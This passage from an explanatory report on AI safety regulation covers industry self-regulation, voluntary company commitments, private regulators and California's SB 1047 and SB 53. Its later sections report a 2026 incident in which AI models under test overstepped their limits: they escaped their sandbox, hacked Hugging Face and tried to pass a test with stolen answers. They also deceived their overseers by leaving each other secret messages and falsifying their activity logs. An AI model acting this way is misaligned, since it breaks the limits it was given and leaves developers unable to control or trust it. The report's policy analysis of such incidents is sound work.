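Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation. This judgment relies largely on historical accounts, and federal regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Shared reputation also gave plant owners a reason to keep embarrassing evidence from coming out. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, such evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

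In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which committed all members to codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years, members assessed their own progress. The association did not require outside inspections, and companies that did badly had little reason to fear expulsion.

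*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more than others in their sectors to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the program started. The comparison can't fully rule out the effect of other differences between the two groups, but it gives no evidence that the program's codes made members cleaner. A heavily polluting company could gain respectability by joining, and the program did little to make it change. The industry association later added outside certification.

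Both industries had a notorious accident and a damaged reputation, so these alone can't explain the difference. INPO sent inspectors, while Responsible Care at first relied on self-assessment. A nuclear operator outside INPO would lose access to important insurance, and one that ignored INPO's advice could get into trouble with the federal regulator. Chemical companies also had government regulators, but Responsible Care did not give them a list of members breaking its codes.

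It also helped that most American electric utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so an operator could share safety lessons or shut down for repairs without losing customers to a competitor. AI developers would lose more by doing either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that major developers founded in 2023, could become something like INPO, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to slow down for safety can look much like an agreement to restrict supply.

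### What AI companies have promised

The first large set of AI safety promises came in July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. Sixteen companies had signed by the summer of 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score badly, but outsiders could not tell it from one that had done nothing.

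At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline and faced no formal penalty. Still, the promises helped make frameworks normal practice among leading developers, and California later made them compulsory for the largest.

The latest promises are more specific. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

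The accord would have outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years. But companies may have to hire them before the minimum standards exist, so the first contracts might not specify what the auditors should check. The accord is also voluntary, and its effect will depend on what happens to a company that misses a deadline or fails an audit. The accord would be more like INPO if the government stopped buying from such a company, and more like early Responsible Care if the company only had to promise to do better.

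A company can also restrain itself without an agreement. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is better evidence of self-restraint than a published framework, because a company that delays loses time against its competitors.

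The effect on the whole industry may be small, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The delay would matter more if rivals also slowed down, as one of the race models predicts when a company's commitment is credible. Anthropic can also reverse the decision at any time, whereas a company bound by law would need permission or risk a penalty.

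### Private regulators with a public license

Some proposals try to combine private expertise with public authority. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that the government set the results it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write detailed requirements, monitor its clients and penalize violations. Competition would encourage regulators to invent better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's automated decisions.

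Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and that leaving the job to industry standards bodies lets private companies make choices that belong to voters. Under their scheme, elected governments would set the aims and specialists would choose the methods. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme might regulate.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a version in which participation is optional. The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over what customers did with their models. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange in which certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. Trout questions whether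 such a bill is needed, because insurers are already starting to cover small and medium-sized failures of AI products without one.

In Shavell's model, liability gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum standard requires. A developer would lose that reason if certification fully protected it from lawsuits. This protection is harder to defend where lawsuits work well than for harms that victims could rarely take to court anyway, unless the private regulator's standard is high enough to make up for the lost incentive.

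Private regulators may also compete for clients by being lenient. A regulator that makes a client delay a profitable model might lose that client to one that would not. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose which agencies rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark respond that the government would audit the regulators and check whether they achieved the required results.

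This answer works well for frequent harms. If one regulator's banks approve twice as many fraudulent payments as another's, officials will soon notice. But it works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose that a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of seeing no disasters and the lax one has an 82% chance, so officials would usually see no difference between them.

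To catch the lax regulator earlier, officials would have to examine its tests and repeat some of them, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without. They could also assign a regulator to each developer instead of letting the developer choose. That would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods.

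## Win political support and keep it

A government has to pass a law before it can regulate AI developers or license private regulators to do so, and public support may not be enough to pass one. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported a survey by TechEquity, which campaigns for economic justice in the technology sector, in which 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws. Yet the governor had vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024, and legislators weakened the second before he signed it.

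### Why popular rules fail

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Everyone benefits from a safety rule whether or not they campaigned for it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to pay for all the lobbying.

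A rule might be worth $10 a year to each of 330 million Americans and cost five developers $200 million a year each. The public would gain $3.3 billion a year and the developers would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a citizen whose letter raised the rule's chances by one in a million would gain only about a thousandth of a cent a year by writing it. A developer that could cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points would gain $20 million a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbyists even if the other four contributed nothing.

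Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson noted that some offer members a private benefit, such as insurance. Rich donors can also pay for campaigns that ordinary supporters would not fund, and AI safety groups rely heavily on such donors.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The four combinations produce different kinds of politics, and AI policy has examples of each.

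| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety duties for frontier developers |
| Many | Few | Client politics | Public money for computing that startups and researchers use |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | The part of an audit rule that developers and auditing firms fight over |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A taxpayer-funded institute that tests models |

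Most safety duties for frontier developers are in the first row, which is the hardest for supporters. The Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that met California's thresholds in 2025, and all of them could afford lobbyists. The people the rules protect are scattered, and most will never know whether a rule prevented an accident that would have hurt them.

A new data center can bring noise, heavy water use and higher power bills to a particular town, so its neighbors have a lot at stake and can easily find each other. Olson's theory would therefore predict more effective opposition to data centers than to careless model testing, even if careless testing is more dangerous.

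### Three ways past the obstacle

A visible disaster can get a rule passed because it creates victims with a large stake and makes inaction risky for politicians. Disasters led to several of the main American drug laws. The clearest case in AI so far came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose such hacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom cited hacks of other companies by AI agents and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI as reasons for the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

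Relying on disasters to prompt regulation is risky, though, because the first one might be too large to recover from, and laws written in a hurry tend to address the accident that prompted them rather than future ones. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told a hearing in 2025 that a serious failure without any rules in place could provoke a reaction that really did stifle innovation.

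A political entrepreneur, someone who commits time and reputation to a cause that benefits many people, can sometimes do the organizing that the public does not. Wilson's best-known example is Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry's safety record. General Motors hired investigators to look into Nader's private life, and its president had to apologize before a Senate committee. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Wiener played a similar role in California and won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Political entrepreneurs can advance their careers through work that would not be worth an ordinary citizen's time, but a cause that depends on one person can stall when that person moves on.

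A rule may also pass because part of the industry wants it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because legal sellers had to close. A similar alliance formed after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, when new coal-fired power plants had to remove a share of the sulfur from their emissions even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists backed the requirement because they wanted cleaner air, and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal backed it to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West.

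The coal rule reduced pollution, but it required some plants to install expensive equipment when cleaner coal would have been cheaper. An official who accepts help from an industry faction should therefore check whether the rule requires a result or only the method that the faction already uses.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test some models before release and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and 164 other companies and organizations opposed it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this.

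Wiener made concessions before the final vote. His amendments, described in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, limited developers' civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and removed the threat of perjury charges. These changes did not end the opposition. That day, August 15, 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom to warn about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy." The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

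In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power, so this objection cannot fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. AI Now attributes the veto to industry pressure. That fits Olson's theory, although nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the pressure influenced him.

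Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, and three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Following them was a good tactic because Newsom would find it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested.

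In July, a California Assembly committee added a requirement for outside audits to the bill and approved it 9–0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Legislators removed the requirement in late August, even though the audits would not have started until 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer, as reported in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They changed the bill again on September 5.

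| Provision | Earlier version | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Included in SB 1047 | None |
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Largest fine for a catastrophic event | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create safety risks | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
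| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in critical safety roles |
| Number of people killed or injured in a catastrophic event | 100 | 50 |

The final version is stricter only in the last row. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day.

It is hard to establish who obtained which concession. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the changes resulted from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. Some of the changes may have been reasonable responses to technical objections, but the public cannot check whether they were.

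The concessions also did little to win over the industry. Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and Meta set up a political fund to resist regulation. But the concessions probably did secure the governor's signature, which SB 1047 had failed to get.

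Whether SB 53 was a good compromise depends on what would have happened without it. It gave California a law that later legislators could strengthen, and it made companies' own promises binding, but it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill. However, a second veto might have left the state with no AI safety law when the breach happened.

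### OpenAI changes sides

On August 21, 2026, about a month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to break into other organizations' systems and access confidential information. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

One explanation is that OpenAI learned from the breach. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the request. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The expense and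 delays suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but they also give it a reason to want competitors to face the same.

The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted to raise a barrier to competitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025, when it argued against state rules. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and that both explanations could be true.

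The barrier would not stop many startups under the current law, because SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. It would matter more for large rivals such as Meta and xAI. OpenAI had already slowed down to improve its security, so it stood to gain from a law that slowed those rivals too.

Neither explanation fully fits the timing. OpenAI was already a large company when it resisted SB 53 in 2025, so the wish for a barrier does not explain why it later changed its position. It had also backed the stronger New York and Illinois laws before asking for changes in California, so the breach cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism," meaning that states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Once California had a law, OpenAI may have preferred similar laws elsewhere to conflicting ones. The company also had a reputation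 to repair after the breach.

The most plausible account is that OpenAI had several motives for supporting regulation by August 2026, and that the breach determined what it asked for. The monitoring duty it proposed closely matches its own accident, and might not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's research without touching anyone else's systems. Legislators can welcome a company's support for a rule and still write a broader one.

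### California's second round

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, too late for an easy amendment. But in early September Newsom signed two bills to support outside checks on AI. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models. An earlier version of the bill would also have given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

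The September 18 executive order required the state's Government Operations Agency to study stronger rules and report within two months. The options to study included placing independent verifiers inside developers' offices, requiring a way to shut down frontier models, and making companies report more types of loss-of-control incidents. The order thus reopened discussion of outside audits, which legislators had removed a year earlier.

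The resulting 85-page report came out on November 18. Its main recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), were that:

- the state should set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies;
- independent organizations should test models during training, development and deployment;
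- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private regulators.

These are still recommendations. Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). A new legislature starts on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. The bills still have to get through the stage at which SB 53 lost its audits.

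### What the 2026 midterms showed

In November 2026, legislators got new evidence on whether opposing AI companies would hurt them at the polls. Super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates, had spent heavily on both sides. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused groups had spent $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups favoring stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

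The campaign was in large part a contest between rival industry factions, so the larger total on the pro-regulation side is weaker evidence against Olson than it seems. Much of that side's money came from within the industry, including $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of a network that supports safety rules. The main opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

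Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage counts. In South Carolina it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Its wins were mostly in safe seats, which are poor evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such wins can inflate a success rate. The cryptocurrency industry's main network could cite a rate of about 92%, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races, compared with all 74 in which its candidate was a favorite.

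The pro-safety side's victories need the same caution. Two groups attacked a total of ten candidates they linked to the AI industry, and all ten lost. But nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Public First network is a better test because it backed candidates from both parties. Among the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won, including Wiener, but four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the results would probably not have split so neatly by party.

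By June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted it.

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues driving votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both figures can be right, because a voter may have several major factors but only one that matters most. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

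The local votes on data centers are the clearest evidence that opinions about AI changed an outcome. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 ballot measures. People voted on these measures separately from candidates, so party loyalty is a less likely explanation. But people who voted against a nearby data center don't necessarily support audits or safety testing, and opposition to data centers was easier to organize.

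Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The evidence fits Hashim's view better, though AI may have tipped some close races that nobody has studied carefully.

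The election could still change policy. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. Voters can hold these politicians to the positions they campaigned on. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money and predicts a strong federal law in early 2027, but President Trump would have to sign it.

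### After the law passes

A law's supporters often move on once it passes, but the companies it covers have to pay for compliance every year, so they still have a reason to seek exemptions, delays or a friendlier regulator. According to AI Now, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential," and 15 months later the company was lobbying against a safety bill. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and pressure grew to apply the EU's existing AI rules more flexibly.

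In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. Those that lasted tended to lead groups to invest in the new arrangements. Airlines reorganized their businesses around deregulation after 1978, which made it hard to reverse. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but created few organized defenders, and Congress soon added new tax breaks.

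AI safety laws can create defenders too. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would serve startups and university researchers, who would have a reason to protect that part of the law. Audit requirements create a market for auditors. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers to act on the November recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But auditors who earn their living from a requirement will defend it even if it does not make anyone safer, so their support is not evidence that it works.

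Deadlines help because a missed date gives supporters something definite to complain about. The September order required recommendations by November 16, and the governor published them two days later. The order also gave the agency until May 1, 2027, to set criteria for independent verifiers, by which time Newsom will have left office. Becerra could revoke the order, and its text gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The federal Clean Air Act, by contrast, lets citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency for missing a mandatory deadline. But an agency under a court order may rush a difficult rule or neglect more urgent work.

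Regular public reporting can bring attention back to a law after the campaign to pass it is over. SB 53 requires California to review the law and summarize incidents every year. But the first summary may omit the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the law's first year, because SB 53 did not require developers to report it. Opponents could then use a short list of incidents to argue that the law is unnecessary, though the list might be short because the law requires too little reporting.

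## Choose which developers and activities the law covers

The scope of a law determines which companies have duties, when in a model's life those duties begin, and which events companies must report. A gap in any of these can leave dangerous work outside an otherwise strict law. For example, California's first incident summary may omit the Hugging Face breach because of how legislators set the law's scope a year before the breach happened.

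### Which companies

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions) to train. The developer's later fine-tuning counts toward the total. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, any company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company must also publish and follow a safety framework, but only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

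New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a computing threshold ten times lower but treats it as a presumption.

| | The three state laws | EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
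| Annual revenue | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | No threshold |
| A model below the computing threshold | Not covered | The Commission can still designate it |
| A model above the computing threshold | Covered | Covered, unless the provider shows that it poses no systemic risk |

The main argument for using training computation to decide which models the law covers is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes rougher as training methods improve.

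The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows how a computation threshold can cover too few models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, listed R1 as an example of a frontier model. Engineers usually estimate training computation as six times the number of active parameters (those in use) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model on which it built R1, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so R1 probably did not qualify as a frontier model under the bill.

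Other methods widen this gap. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a trained model use more computation on each question. Both can increase capability without adding much to the number that the law counts.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too much as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and prices halved every two years, it would cost $12.5 million in six years, which many companies far behind the frontier could afford.

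The revenue test protects such companies from the heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it to avoid overburdening startups. But a developer can be dangerous before it sells anything. A startup that had raised $5 billion from investors and used its models only for its own research would not need a safety framework. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not need one until 2028.

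Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large ones. A threshold based on spending on AI research or computing would cover well-funded startups, but it would be harder to check because companies have some freedom in how they classify spending.

### The developer or its customers

Most companies that sell AI products adapt a model that another company trained. SB 53 places its duties on the company that originally trained the model. Some critics would rather regulate how models are used, as Governor Newsom suggested when he vetoed SB 1047.

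*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that can set a minimum safety level for a general-purpose developer's model, for the finished product that a specialist builds from it, or for both. The developer first decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, then adds its own investment and sells the product. The two share the revenue.

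In the paper's basic example, revenue equals the product's final performance plus its final safety, and each company gets half. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds to performance plus the square of what it adds to safety. With no rule, each adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is therefore 0.5.

Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the rule makes it less safe. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever the developer does. If the developer keeps adding 0.25, it earns 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625, for a gain of 0.1875. If it adds nothing, the specialist has to do all the work of reaching 0.4, and the developer gains 0.2 without spending anything. The developer therefore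 stops investing in safety.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | No higher than the developer's | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In this example, a minimum on the specialist alone backfires between 0.375 and 0.5 and has no effect below that range. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety, but the specialist provides all of it. A minimum of 0.4, which backfires when it applies only to the specialist, raises safety to 0.65 when it applies to the developer, because the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25.

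Higher safety minimums for both companies can leave both better off. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so both invest too little. They would earn more if each added 0.5 units of safety. But once the developer had done so, the specialist would make more money by adding only 0.25, so the developer can't rely on a promise to add 0.5. A law that requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product would hold the specialist to that promise. If the minimums were much higher, such as 1.25 and 2.5, both companies would lose money by making the product, so neither would take part.

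Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum on the specialist backfires whenever costs take this general squared form and the companies would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. In their simulations, the problem remained even when the companies could renegotiate how they split the revenue.

The result depends on several assumptions, though. Customers have to be willing to pay for safety, because otherwise the companies would provide none without a rule, and there would be no safety to lose. The model also has only one developer and one specialist. If the specialist could choose among several developers, it might switch to one with a safer AI model, and the developer that cut back on safety would lose its business. Laufer and colleagues leave the effect of competition as an open question.

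For severe risks, the model's most doubtful assumption is that a specialist can make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out. A hospital supplier can add checks on medical advice, but it can't stop someone from stealing the developer's weights. Even a strict rule on specialists wouldn't prevent that kind of danger. The model also leaves out harm to the public, so "better off" refers only to the two companies' profits.

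The model is therefore more useful as an argument against regulating only uses than as a guide to how high the minimums should be. It also suggests that a law on uses may be backfiring if, after it takes effect, developers start dropping safeguards and telling customers to add their own.

### Whether the July breach was a critical safety incident

A rule on specialists would also come too late for dangers that arise before a model reaches customers. OpenAI was still testing its models' hacking ability internally when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

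SB 53 did not exempt OpenAI just because the model was still being tested. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish one for the unreleased model in the test. But the duty to report incidents also applies to internal use. The law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes evaluations in only one of its four parts, and that exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior in question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran.

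Two parts of the definition apply only if there is death or bodily injury. One covers theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them. The other covers loss of control of a frontier model, a term SB 53 does not define. The escape may well have been a loss of control, but there are no reports that it injured anyone.

Another part covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The breach fits well with the conduct the statute lists here, which includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nothing made public about the breach suggests harm on that scale.

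The remaining part requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions soon after the breach.

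Arnold and Llerena thought it could be argued that the models had used deception, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the models might have just used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and most improvements in capability increase the possible harm to some degree.

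The case that the agents had used deception became stronger in late August, after Snow had told legislators that the breach fell below the threshold. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs is much closer to deceiving a developer than escaping from a test environment is.

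It is still debatable whether the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could argue that models that escape, attack another company and tamper with their logs have shown behavior that the statute describes as catastrophic when the harm is large enough. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for the test, so their conduct revealed little about the risk from its released products. SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. Snow's conclusion was defensible in early August, but later evidence weakened it.

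Legislators narrowed the bill's definition by limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable aim, but the definition missed other cases of AI agents getting into outside companies' systems, including incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

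### The same definition in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four-part definition almost word for word, so the same difficulty would arise under both laws if a similar breach happened in 2027. Their laws differ from California's mainly in how sure a developer must be before it reports. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's text also sets a 72-hour deadline that starts with reasonable belief.

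Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) counts New York's deadline and lower standard of certainty as a win for the state's legislators. The lower standard would help when the facts are unclear, because a developer that found signs of altered logs could not wait to report them until it had proved deception. But it doesn't change how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. A developer that knows nobody was hurt and reasonably believes that catastrophic risk has not increased still has nothing to report.

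New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an unreleased model tested entirely in California. However, New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it ask for reports on less serious events. Developers would probably object that the legislature had already decided which incidents count. The Illinois bill, as passed by the state Senate, has no similar clause.

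### Ways to widen the scope, and their costs

One remedy is to require reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. NASA has collected such reports from American aviation since 1976 through a confidential system. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, which gives pilots a reason to report mistakes nobody else noticed.

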